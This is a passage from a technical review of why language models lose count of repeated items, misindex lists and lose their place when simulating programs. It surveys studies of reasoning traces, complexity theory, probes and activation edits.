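4. In a run of identical items, no item differs from its neighbours, so a written count does not show the model where to resume.
5. Written reasoning should therefore do little for a count of identical items and much more for tasks whose steps the model can name and find again.

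The conclusion fits the finding that turning reasoning on left the median CC unchanged. It also fits the results of a test in which four coloured objects start in four locations, a list of swaps moves them around, and the model must say where one object ends up. Reasoning increased the number of swaps a model could follow in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, while the same models' CC rose by a factor of only 1.07. The size of the gain in swaps is uncertain because many of the scans with reasoning on ended before establishing a clear limit. Among the eight models with more usable results, the median factor was 3.0.

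The swaps also show that a landmark need not be unique. Four locations allow only six different pairs, so each pair occurs about 50 times in a list of 300 swaps. A model that remembers only "swap B and C" cannot tell which of these lines it has reached. But four swaps in a row can form 1,296 different sequences, so a short stretch of the list usually identifies the place. In a run of identical a's, no stretch identifies the place, however many items the model looks at together.

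The fourth step is the most open to objection, because identical items still occupy different positions and a transformer receives information about position. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy about five times as many a's as it could count, so it can evidently move through the sequence one item at a time. If it could attach a number to each item as it copied, it would have the count. The runaway lists suggest that adding the numbers changes the task, because the model can then continue its own list without returning to the input. When items are identical, a model may therefore be able to keep its place while copying but unable to recover it once lost.

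Another of Dai and Fan's tests is harder to reconcile with the argument. They asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to count how often one digit occurs in a long row of mixed digits. The changing digits provide local landmarks, yet the model counted only 326 occurrences, compared with 352 items when they were all identical. The model also had to read and ignore the other digits, which may have cancelled any benefit from the landmarks.

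### Counting items that can be told apart

A better test uses items that are easy to name. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid 1 to 20 records in essay passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each record gave a different city and its score in an imaginary audit, and the model had to count the records. They compared answers with and without reasoning in 12 models or pairs of closely related models, using 30 passages for each combination of count and length.

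Without reasoning, the models failed at small counts even in the shortest passages. Median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Distinct items alone were clearly not enough for accurate counting. With reasoning, average accuracy over all counts and passage lengths rose by 28 to 63 percentage points.

Several of these models also appear in Dai and Fan's tests. The table gives a rough comparison for two of them:

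| Model | Identical items, reasoning off → on | Hidden records, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | CC rose from 25 to 28 | Accuracy rose from 45% to 97% |
| Gemma 4 26B | CC fell by 40% | Accuracy rose from 52% to 93% |

In its traces on identical items, Gemma counted the sequence, expressed doubt about the result and recounted in groups until it reached the output limit. Reasoning had opposite effects on the two tests in the same model, as the landmark argument predicts, although the tests differ in more than their landmarks. The model also has to find the records among thousands of irrelevant words.

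Shan and colleagues examined how two of the models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, used their traces. Just before a model wrote down a record, certain parts of its network directed most of their attention to that record in the passage. When the researchers disabled those parts, failures to produce the next record rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Disabling randomly chosen parts in the same layers raised the failures by only 10 and 7 points. The models thus used the trace to keep their place in the passage, with each named city helping them find the next.

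The final number also came from the trace. Shan and colleagues kept the completed trace fixed and erased the network's internal activity for the records in the passage. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they instead erased the activity for the trace, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. These models used what they had written, unlike many of the models whose wrong traces Dai and Fan examined. The difference may be partly due to selection, since Shan and colleagues analysed only traces in which they could identify the listed items.

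The experiment supports the claim that landmarks make written reasoning useful, but it does not show that they let a model count higher than it can with identical items. The experiment goes up to only 20 records, and Qwen3 8B can already count 25 identical items without reasoning. A decisive comparison would need several hundred distinguishable items.

Landmarks also do not prevent a trace from running on. Shan and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B passages of 100,000 tokens that each contained a single record. The model answered 22 of 30 cases correctly without reasoning and 14 with it. Twelve traces reached the output limit. Nine of these repeated phrases, and the other three kept listing years, scores, paragraph numbers or supposed records. The passages were far longer than the 32,768 tokens the model was originally built for. In a separate run with a setting that extends this range, reasoning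 improved average accuracy at every length tested.

The evidence from short lists is mixed. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, the reasoning model tested by Ait Hou and colleagues, miscounted more than half of the lists of common words. This is a problem for the landmark argument only if the model listed the words in its trace, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it did so or merely estimated their number. Some newer models count short lists reliably. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports accuracies of 78%, 96% and 100% for Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 items.

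Models that count objects in images face a similar problem, and marking each object as they count it could give them landmarks. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) compared direct answers with a procedure in which the model points to each object and tags it. Tagging helped only the models that could point precisely. Most tracking errors were skipped objects, and double counts were rare. Some models also gave a total that differed from the number of tags they had placed.

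## Why the count is lost inside the network

A model that answers without writing a trace has to do the whole count in one pass through its layers. Complexity theory identifies limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, but those limits do not explain why models lose count at 50 or 100 items. Experiments that read and alter a network's internal activity give a better idea of where the count goes wrong.

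### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so theorists compare it to a circuit of fixed depth. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including threshold gates, which test whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. These proofs assume log precision, meaning the number of digits in the network's arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to represent positions and sums.

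Counting falls within this limit, because threshold gates can test for "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on. The theorem therefore does not rule out exact counting in one pass, at any input length.

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It is a standard hard case because changing any single bit changes the answer. Attention computes weighted averages over positions, so if it weights n bits equally, changing one bit shifts the average by only 1/n. As the string grows, the network must distinguish values that are closer together. Fixed-depth circuits with polynomially many gates cannot compute parity using only AND, OR and NOT gates, but they can do so easily with threshold gates. This places parity in TC⁰, along with counting, though both require precision.

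A run of identical items is also hard to count because items and commas make up almost the same proportions of a sequence of 20 as of a sequence of 200, so an average over their content carries almost no information about length. A model can get around this by spreading attention evenly over the whole input, including the marker at its start. The marker then receives 1/(n + 1) of the attention, where n is the number of tokens after it. Later layers could in principle work out n from that share, but to tell 100 tokens from 101 they would have to distinguish 0.0099 from 0.0098.

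Permutation composition, the task of finding where each object ends up after a series of swaps, is hard for a different reason. The order of the swaps matters, since swapping A with B and then B with C gives a different arrangement from the reverse. A network can add items in parallel because additions work in any order, but it cannot reorder swaps this way. With five or more objects, the problem is as hard as any in the class NC¹. So is the general problem of simulating finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read their input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that one-pass transformers cannot simulate every automaton unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class, a result they credit to Liu and colleagues, among others.

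Theorists generally believe that the two classes differ, but no one had proved this when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October 2026, none of which includes a proof that the classes differ. The limit also does not apply to Dai and Fan's four-object swap test, because TC⁰ circuits can compose permutations of up to four objects.

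### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Any problem that a finite automaton can solve, and some others |
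| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help. With about n steps, a transformer can simulate a machine that updates a counter for each input symbol, so counting with a trace is also possible in theory.

The positive results in the last two rows depend on three assumptions about the architecture:

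- **Saturated attention:** each attention head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and gives the others none.
- **Strict causal masking:** a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.
- **Projected pre-norm:** each layer can normalise a selected part of the activity instead of all of it.

Standard transformers differ on all three points. The upper limits in the table hold with or without these assumptions.

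Other theorems use different assumptions. Li and colleagues assumed finite precision and showed that written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers (summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, 2026). Feng and colleagues, cited by Merrill and Sabharwal, showed that chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without it.

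One part of Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows how far the idealised network is from a real one. To look up an earlier value by its number, the network stores each number q as the direction of the vector (q, 1, −q, −1). It compares two numbers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals 1 only if the numbers are equal. For 50 and 51, the cosine is about 0.99999992. Saturated attention can use this small difference because it always picks the exact maximum, but in 16-bit precision the cosine rounds to 1.

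None of these theorems predicts failure at a particular length. The upper limits concern a single network that must work for inputs of every length, so they allow a first failure at 30 items or at 3 million. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Dai and Fan add that commercial models differ from the idealised ones in architecture and numerical precision, and conclude that no result predicts or forbids counting at any length.

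### Reading and editing a network's activity

A linear probe estimates a quantity from the network's activity at one layer and position. The activity is a list of thousands of numbers, h, and the probe is a weighted sum:

estimated count = w · h + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples whose counts they know. Because there are far more weights than counts, a probe can fit almost any labels, even meaningless ones. Researchers therefore test it on counts they left out of the fit, or compare it with a probe fitted to shuffled labels.

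A successful probe shows that the count can be read from the network's activity, but the network may not use that information. An activation edit tests whether it does. Researchers change the activity, let the remaining layers run and check whether the answer changes. They can move the activity along the probe's direction w, erase part of it, or replace it with activity from another prompt, called the donor. They also make random edits of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance might change the answer.

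### Where the count is readable

Dai and Fan probed six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and 24 to 80 layers: two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, Gemma 4 26B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.6 35B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered without writing a reasoning trace first. The probes read the activity at four depths for the last token of the prompt.

Within each model's counting capacity, probes could read the count at every depth. They explained at least 94% of the variation in counts left out of the fit, with typical errors of 0.2 to 3.2 items. When rounded, the best probe's estimates in each model matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. The probes were most precise in the early layers, and the share of exact matches fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer.

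Within capacity, a probe's reading rises by about one for each added item. Just past capacity, the reading at the earliest probed layer still rose by 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models, but by only 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. At the last layer, the reading fell as items were added in all six models. No probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time in this range, so the early layers retained only rough information about the number of items.

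A weakness of these readings is that the probes were fitted below capacity and applied above it. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and applied it to lists of 11 to 15. It never gave the right number, and its average reading stayed near 10. But when they fitted the probe to every length except one from 11 to 14, it identified the missing length more than 70% of the time, so the first probe had failed on activity that did contain the count. The falling readings in Dai and Fan's study could therefore partly reflect a change in how the network encodes large counts, rather than a loss of the count.

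Dai and Fan fitted another probe to the activity at each item, in sequences up to about 1.25 times capacity. It explained 93% to 99% of the variation in the running count. That is still far from exact counting, because for counts spread evenly from 1 to 100, explaining 99% of the variation leaves a typical error of about three items.

### Which edits change the answer

Dai and Fan then edited the activity in several ways, with very different results.

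| Edit | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Move the last prompt token's activity along the probe's direction | Almost never changes it, in any model |
| Replace that token's whole activity at the last layer with a donor's | Changes its first token to the donor's in 20 of 20 trials per model |
| Shift the count at many item positions, in the middle layers | Moves it by 0.20 to 0.52 per item of shift in three models, and by at most 0.08 in the other three |
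| Replace the activity of the last 8 to 12 items with a donor's | Makes the count continue from the donor's in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases in three models |

The first edit's size does not explain why it failed. In one model, an edit meant to change the count by 20 moved the activity by 57% of the distance between real counts, but the answer stayed the same. The probe's direction accounted for only 3% to 9% of the difference in activity between two counts. A probe can therefore read the count accurately from a feature that has no visible effect on the answer.

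A network may also represent a count along a curve rather than a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, so it has to track how many characters they contain. Gurnee and colleagues found that the activity for successive character counts lies along a curve. Groups of features each respond to part of the range, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads then transform these curves to help predict the line break. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up study, found that size alone does not determine how well an open model predicts line breaks.

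If item counts also lie on a curve, an edit along a straight line would move the activity off it. But curvature does not fully explain Dai and Fan's result, because they also rotated a repeating pattern in the activity that tracked the count's last digit. This changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model, never by the intended amount. The position of the edit also matters, because later layers can recompute the answer from the items even after an edit to the last token.

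The last token's activity reliably determines the answer only late in the network. In Llama 3.3 70B, replacing that activity began to transfer most answers at layer 68 of 80. This happened at the same layer when the model copied a number from the prompt, and at layer 65 when it looked one up in a list. These late layers seem to output numbers regardless of the task, with the counting itself happening earlier.

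The edits to item positions give the best evidence of where that happens. In gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, shifting the running count up by eight in the middle layers raised the answer by about two to four. The same shift had no effect at the first probed layer, presumably because later layers recomputed the count from the tokens, and none after the answer had formed. In the other three models, the evidence shows only that the count is readable. Those models may use it at layers between those tested or by another route. Beyond capacity, the shift had almost no effect in any model.

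The last edit in the table tests whether the count carries over to new items. Suppose the original sequence has 20 items, the donor has 30, and five more items follow. A model that continues from the donor's activity should answer 35, while one that recounts the text should answer 25. In gpt-oss-20b, the answer followed the donor when Dai and Fan replaced the last eight items, but replacing only the last one, two or four had no effect. The running count is therefore spread over several recent items.

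Dai and Fan applied the same method to object tracking in Gemma 4 26B. They gave the model a history of two swaps and replaced its activity at the last line with activity from a donor history that had a different first swap. The model then gave the donor's location for an affected object in 28% to 59% of cases, depending on the version of the task, compared with 13% to 39% when they wrote back the original activity. It still reported the text of the first swap correctly every time. When the model could reason before answering, it reread the swaps and recovered the correct location in 38 of 39 cases. This supports the landmark argument, because the model could use the history to rebuild the state.

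### Late layers that override the count

On short inputs, the correct count is often still present late in the network, and the error seems to arise when the model turns it into an answer. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Several studies trace wrong counts to the last feed-forward parts of the network.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* examined letter counting in small open models. Probes at the last token of a word recovered a letter's count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen 2.5 3B, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

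Datta and colleagues then used a logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the activity at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right one grew by about 4 percentage points in the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer, then by another 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in its feed-forward part. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last layer's feed-forward part.

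The gap alone is weak evidence that these layers suppress a correct answer. Datta and colleagues measured it only on prompts the models got wrong, where the final output must favour a wrong number. The gap can also grow if the wrong answer gains probability while the right one loses none. An experiment on Qwen 2.5 3B provides some causal support. Inserting one last-layer attention head's activity from a prompt with the desired answer made that answer less likely. The effect was modest, and the experiments covered only models of up to 9 billion parameters.

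Ait Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern for lists. When the model answered incorrectly, their probes recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. Probes fitted to the model's own answer recovered that answer in only 40% to 76% of the same cases. The model's internal activity reflected the true length more clearly than the number it was about to give.

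If a late layer overwrites a correct count, altering that layer's output should repair some answers. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of the feed-forward part of one late layer by −0.5. On odd-length lists the models had miscounted, this fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. All three models tend to replace odd counts with even ones, so similar wrong answers can have different causes inside the network.

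The edit was not a usable repair even in Qwen 2.5 32B, where it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Another edit, which moved the activity towards its average for a chosen count, fixed 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models, but in Gemma it cut accuracy on previously correct answers from 100% to 35%. These edits show that late activity affects the answer, but they do not isolate a mechanism that only blocks the right count.

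Two other studies from 2026, cited by Ait Hou and colleagues, suggest more specific causes. Venkatesh found that a late feed-forward component overwrites a correct count of repeated tokens when the input has a certain format. Garcia found that the directions that represent counts in the network line up poorly with those that produce digits in the output. Both explanations concern counts that can still be read from the network, so they do not account for the loss of precision that Dai and Fan found beyond capacity, where even the early probes no longer gave an exact number.

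### How counting in groups works

Dividing a long sequence into short groups keeps each count within the range a model can handle. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) inserted vertical bars between groups of identical words, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". They asked models to write a subtotal for each group and then add them. The table shows accuracy on the longest lists tested, which had 41 to 50 items for the first three models and 91 to 100 for the last two.

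| Model | No groups, no steps | No groups, written steps | Groups, no steps | Groups and written steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most of the models, neither groups nor written steps helped much alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on groups even when it wasn't told to write subtotals, probably because it reasons before answering anyway.

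Hasani and colleagues traced the process in Qwen 2.5 7B. To read the count at a token, they copied its activity into a blank counting prompt and let the model produce a number. The count restarted after each vertical bar. Each group's total was clearest at its last comma and, in the first group, also at its last item. When the model wrote a subtotal, attention heads in layers 19 to 23 of 28 focused on these final tokens. When it wrote the overall total, they focused on the subtotals in the trace and largely ignored the original items.

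Editing the model's internal activity confirmed that it used this information. Erasing the activity at a group's last item and comma sharply reduced the probability of the correct subtotal. Blocking individual attention heads showed that one head in layer 22 mattered most for the subtotals and another in the same layer for the final sum.

The researchers also swapped the model's internal activity at one subtotal between two prompts. In their example, the first prompt has subtotals of 7, 4 and 8, which total 19, and the second has 5, 6 and 3, which total 14. Swapping the middle subtotals would make the totals 21 and 12. Across many such pairs, the model's answers shifted towards the new sums, even though the written subtotals stayed the same. The final sum therefore depends on the activity at the written subtotals, not only on the visible digits.

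The role of the last comma also helps explain why separators matter. Dai and Fan summarise an earlier study in which Hasani and colleagues found an internal counter that updates with each item and uses separators as shortcuts, so a network can read the running count from a comma instead of combining information from all the items before it. A model that has learned to do this with commas may do it less well with an unfamiliar separator, which would fit the large drops in capacity that some models show when section signs replace commas.

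Hasani and colleagues attribute the limit on ungrouped counting to the number of layers, because the count builds up from layer to layer and eventually saturates. But depth cannot be the only factor, since in Dai and Fan's experiments the 30-layer Gemma 4 26B gave exact answers at about 75 different counts, while the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B did so at only about 30.

Grouping does not remove the limit in practice either, although Hasani and colleagues argue that it could in principle. Qwen 2.5 7B was right on 95% of grouped lists of 11 to 20 items, which contain about two groups each. If its only errors were independent miscounts within groups, this would mean it counted each group correctly about 97.5% of the time. It would then be right on about 86% of lists of 41 to 50 items, which contain about six groups, but it was right on 24%. Most of the additional errors must have another source,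 such as matching subtotals to the wrong groups or adding them incorrectly.

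## Losing track of position in lists and in simulated programs

A model can count the items in a list correctly and still return the wrong one when a user asks for the second from the end. A lookup requires the model to match a number to a particular item, not just produce a total. Simulating a program involves many such lookups, and the model must also keep its place in the code.

### Four ways to ask for an item

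*The Position Curse*, which found that some Qwen models count short lists reliably, also tested lookup on the same lists. Each list had 5, 10 or 20 items, either letters or words. The researchers defined four index operators, which differ in where the search starts and which direction it runs. The table applies each operator to an invented list of L = 5 letters: K, D, R, M, T.

| Operator | What it asks for | Position of the answer | Example with n = 2 |
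|---|---|---|---|
| End⁺ | The nth item from the start | n | D |
| End⁻ | The nth item from the end | L − n + 1 | M |
| Rel⁺ | The item n places after the one at position r | r + n | M, starting from D |
| Rel⁻ | The item n places before the one at position r | r − n | D, starting from M |

Written in full, the backward lookup from the end is

S[−n] = s(L − n + 1)

where s(k) is the kth item from the start. For the second item from the end of the example list, this gives s(5 − 2 + 1) = s(4), which is M. The formula needs the "+ 1" because the last item is itself the first from the end, so n = 1 has to give position 5. A model that only subtracts 2 from 5 arrives at position 3 and answers R, which is an off-by-one error.

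The error can also come from mixing two numbering schemes. Python numbers list items from zero, so M is item 3 and the correct rule is L − n, without the "+ 1". A model that gets 3 from the Python rule but counts from one answers R, and one that uses 4 as a Python index answers T. A model that miscounts the list as six letters also answers T. In a relative lookup, such as finding the letter two places after D, the correct answer is M, but a model that counts D itself as the first place answers R.

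The researchers put three worked examples before each question, so that wrong answers would not simply reflect confusion about where the numbering starts. They also reversed the questions, giving the model an item and asking for its position.

### Forward and backward lookup

On lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5 9B found the nth item from the start 83.9% of the time, but the nth from the end only 16.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The same model counted the items with 100% accuracy, so it could have subtracted from the length to convert a position from the end into a position from the start. If it had done this reliably, it would have scored about as well backward as forward.

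Qwen3.5 9B also struggled with distance. When asked how far one item was from another, it was right only 15.2% of the time at length 20. Other model families did better on these relative questions, but backward lookup was less accurate than forward lookup across the open-weight and commercial models tested. Qwen3.5 4B's backward answers also clustered on a few positions, whatever position the question named. Some models similarly favor particular numbers when they count.

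Claude Opus 4.6 answered wrongly 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last letter in a list of four, such as X, V, Z, Y. It also usually failed when asked to repeat the second-to-last branch of a Python statement with only two branches, where the correct answer was the first branch. The researchers had turned reasoning off and told the model to give only the answer. The results therefore show what the model does in one pass, but give little evidence of how often it would fail if it could write out the list first.

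The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a network may attach a running number to each item as it reads a list. The last item's number is then the length of the list, and the other numbers let the network find items by counting from the start. But it cannot attach an item's distance from the end, because it has not yet seen how many items follow. To get that distance, it has to retrieve two numbers later and subtract one from the other.

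They add that rotary position embeddings make the subtraction harder. This common method tells a transformer where its tokens are by rotating the vectors that determine which positions attend to each other. It does not rotate the vectors that carry information between positions, so a token's position does not directly become part of what the network copies. This part of the explanation is less convincing, because if the network has already attached a running number to each item, later layers can use those numbers however the network learned the positions. A lack of practice at subtracting the numbers might explain the errors just as well.

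### What reasoning and training change

Writing out a list could make backward lookup much easier. If the model numbers the letters in its trace, the numbers mark their positions, and it can read off the second line from the bottom. To test whether reasoning helps, the researchers allowed several Qwen models up to 256 tokens for it. Average accuracy over the four lookup tasks rose from 63% to 94% in Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, with nearly all of the gain in the backward tasks. In Qwen3.5 2B and 4B, average accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly.

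A model can number 20 letters within 256 tokens only if it starts promptly and does not check its work at length. The small models might therefore do better with a higher token limit, and the test does not show whether they lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

Training experiments give stronger evidence that lack of practice matters. The researchers built a training set called PosBench from artificial lists, lines of code, and lists and tables from existing data. About 70% of the questions in the examples they generated ran backward. They then trained four small open-weight models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Lookup improved in all four models. Retraining all the weights improved them less consistently.

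The gains carried over to Python expressions that were not in the training set. The table shows how accurately Qwen3.5 4B evaluated five kinds of expression, where xs is a list.

| Expression | Example | Before training | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Forward | xs[k] | 93% | 99% |
| Backward | xs[-k] | 17% | 71% |
| Position from arithmetic | xs[a+b] | 22% | 68% |
| Lookup after another operation | sorted(xs)[k] | 23% | 72% |
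| Nested | xs[xs[k]] | 6% | 44% |
| Average | | 32.2% | 70.8% |

The improvement in backward indexing suggests that the architecture does not prevent a network from subtracting positions. Nested lookup, where the model must find one item and use its value as the position of the next, all before writing its answer, remained the hardest task. Larger models did not necessarily gain more, since the average for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B rose only from 43.8% to 52.6%.

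### Where simulated programs go wrong

Indexing errors also occur in models that write long traces. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict the output of Python programs without running them. They chose 12 inputs for each of 427 programs from the programming problem collections HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Five inputs were ordinary, five were edge cases such as empty strings or very large numbers, and two were invalid, so the model had to recognise that the program would fail. This gave 20,496 predictions.

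The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. The description of the experiment names o4-mini, but the results tables label it "GPT-4o", a different model that does not write a trace before it answers. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, collection and type of input. Among valid inputs, the models failed nearly twice as often on edge cases as on ordinary ones.

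In Abdollahi and colleagues' study, three researchers independently marked the program statement where the first wrong step occurred in each failed trace. They also recorded why the trace as a whole went wrong. Three others reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion before sorting the reasons into nine categories.

Just over half of the first wrong steps on valid inputs occurred at basic statements, such as assignments and arithmetic. About a tenth occurred at print statements, which only display a result the program has already computed. The error categories show more about what went wrong, and their published counts add up to 1,400 failures on valid inputs across the four models.

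| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computation, including miscounted lengths | 670 | 47.9% |
| Indexing | 127 | 9.1% |
| Misreported final output | 116 | 8.3% |
| Skipped statements | 113 | 8.1% |
| Unchecked facts or faulty logic | 99 | 7.1% |
| Misread input | 97 | 6.9% |
| Control flow, such as a misjudged condition | 89 | 6.4% |
| Misunderstood built-in functions | 55 | 3.9% |
| Hallucinated values or program errors | 34 | 2.4% |

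The study's text ranks control flow second, ahead of indexing, but by these sums indexing is second and control flow seventh. Indexing errors were still rare: they made 127 of 17,080 predictions on valid inputs wrong, or about one in 134.

Indexing errors accounted for a larger share of failures on ordinary inputs (72 of 495, or 15%) than on edge cases (55 of 905, or 6%). The main reason is that computation errors rose from 191 on ordinary inputs to 479 on edge cases, where the numbers are often extreme. A test with many edge cases therefore understates how large a share of failures indexing causes in everyday code.

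### Wrong windows and wrong directions

Abdollahi and colleagues divide indexing errors into two kinds. In the first, the model selects the wrong part of a sequence. For example, Gemini treated s[13] and s[14] as the same element of a sequence s, so it missed a change between them and produced the wrong output. Python counts from zero, so these are the 14th and 15th elements. A model that switches between counting from zero and counting from one can easily merge or skip neighbouring elements.

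The second kind of error is running a loop in the wrong direction. Claude had to interpret the Python line "for i in range(-11, 0, -1)". The three numbers are the start, the stopping value and the step. The step of −1 leads from −11 to −12, away from the stopping value of 0, so Python ends the loop before the first pass. Claude instead listed 11 values, from −11 up to −1, as if the step were +1. It chose the direction from the two endpoints and ignored the sign of the step.

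The 9.1% share understates how often the models lost their place, because similar errors appear in other categories. In one error classed as computation, Gemini received a list of 50 a's and 50 b's and counted 48 of each. The published table does not separate such miscounts from errors in addition or multiplication, so readers cannot add them to the indexing errors.

In another example, classed as misreported output, Gemini correctly worked out the string "aaayyyaba" but swapped the last two letters in its answer, giving "aaayyyaab". Skipped statements also include cases where the model lost its place in the code, as when Gemini left out updates inside a loop. Indexing, control flow and skipped statements together account for 329 failures, or 23.5%. This is a rough estimate of the errors that involve position, because it includes some misjudged conditions unrelated to position and leaves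 out miscounts.

The researchers examined only traces with wrong outputs, so these counts leave out any case in which a model lost its place but still gave the right output.

### Positions inside strings

Strings are a particular source of indexing errors, because a program indexes them by character while the model receives them as tokens. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied CWM, an open-weight model trained on records of Python programs running. CWM simulates a program by writing out each executed command, followed by the values of the variables. It correctly predicted the output of 85% of the 800 short programs in the CruxEval-O benchmark. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers, excluding runs that exceeded the token limit. Many of the errors involved indexing, slicing or the exact behaviour of string functions near a boundary.

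Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another to separate the effect of data type from the effect of program structure. With five nested functions, CWM answered every question correctly for lists, sets, numbers and four other data types, though there were only ten questions per type. For strings, Rahmani kept only functions that CWM handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95%. Accuracy fell to 75% with two nested functions and 25% with five. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, accuracy with five would have been about 79%.

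Rahmani attributes this to changes in tokenization. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the string "a-.-.b" splits into the tokens "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b". A model asked to split the string at the separator therefore cannot find the "-." token in it. Each string function can also change how the following text divides into tokens, which may be why errors accumulate so quickly.

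Another of Rahmani's examples fits this explanation less well. CWM had to search a string containing "BaB" for a B with a space on both sides. There was no match, but the model reported one at position 1. The string did not contain the token for a space followed by B, which should have helped the model conclude that there was no match.

### Losing the place in a loop

Loops repeat the same lines of code, so one pass can look much like the next. *The Position Curse* used lists whose items differ, but in a loop the model may have only the changing values and a pass number to track its position. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested how much the number helps by giving models descriptions of the path a program takes, with each pass through a loop labelled "iteration: 1" and so on.

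Removing these labels lowered the accuracy of models without reasoning by 4 to 11 percentage points. Reasoning models lost more but remained more accurate overall. Only Qwen3-235B did about as well without the labels, possibly because it could work out the pass numbers itself. The labels act as landmarks, so the result extends the landmark argument from lists to code.

Predicting values in a loop is also harder than predicting which branch a program takes. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) attributes this to the loop's chain of intermediate values, where one wrong value can make all the later ones wrong. Giving partial credit raised scores by 15% for branches but only 2.6% for loops, which is consistent with a model usually getting the rest of a loop wrong after one mistake. Turning reasoning on or increasing it raised loop scores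 by 5.9% on average.

A model can lose its place even when each pass has an explicit number. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a message into a fixed-length fingerprint. The calculation has 64 rounds, numbered 0 to 63, in four blocks of 16. In the main test, software tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to call them in the right order and pass the values from one round to the next. It gave the round number each time it asked for a round's constants.

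In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, skipping the second half of the third block. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the second half of the second block. Pai and Xian note that no successful run contained the jump from 39 to 48, but none could have, because the fingerprint depends on every round.

After a jump, the model keeps resuming at the start of a block, which it would not do if it lost count at random. The round number evidently did not keep it in sequence, and it seems to have been drawn to the boundary between blocks. Each round takes three calls, so a run that misses eight rounds ends after 172 calls instead of 196. Pai and Xian give 172 calls as an example of a run that stopped early, so some of those early stops may be the same jump.

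A model can also lose its place in the code while updating the values correctly. Rahmani found that the main problem in CWM's long simulations was that the model got the next command wrong, then applied the wrong operation to the right values.

### Right outputs with wrong counts

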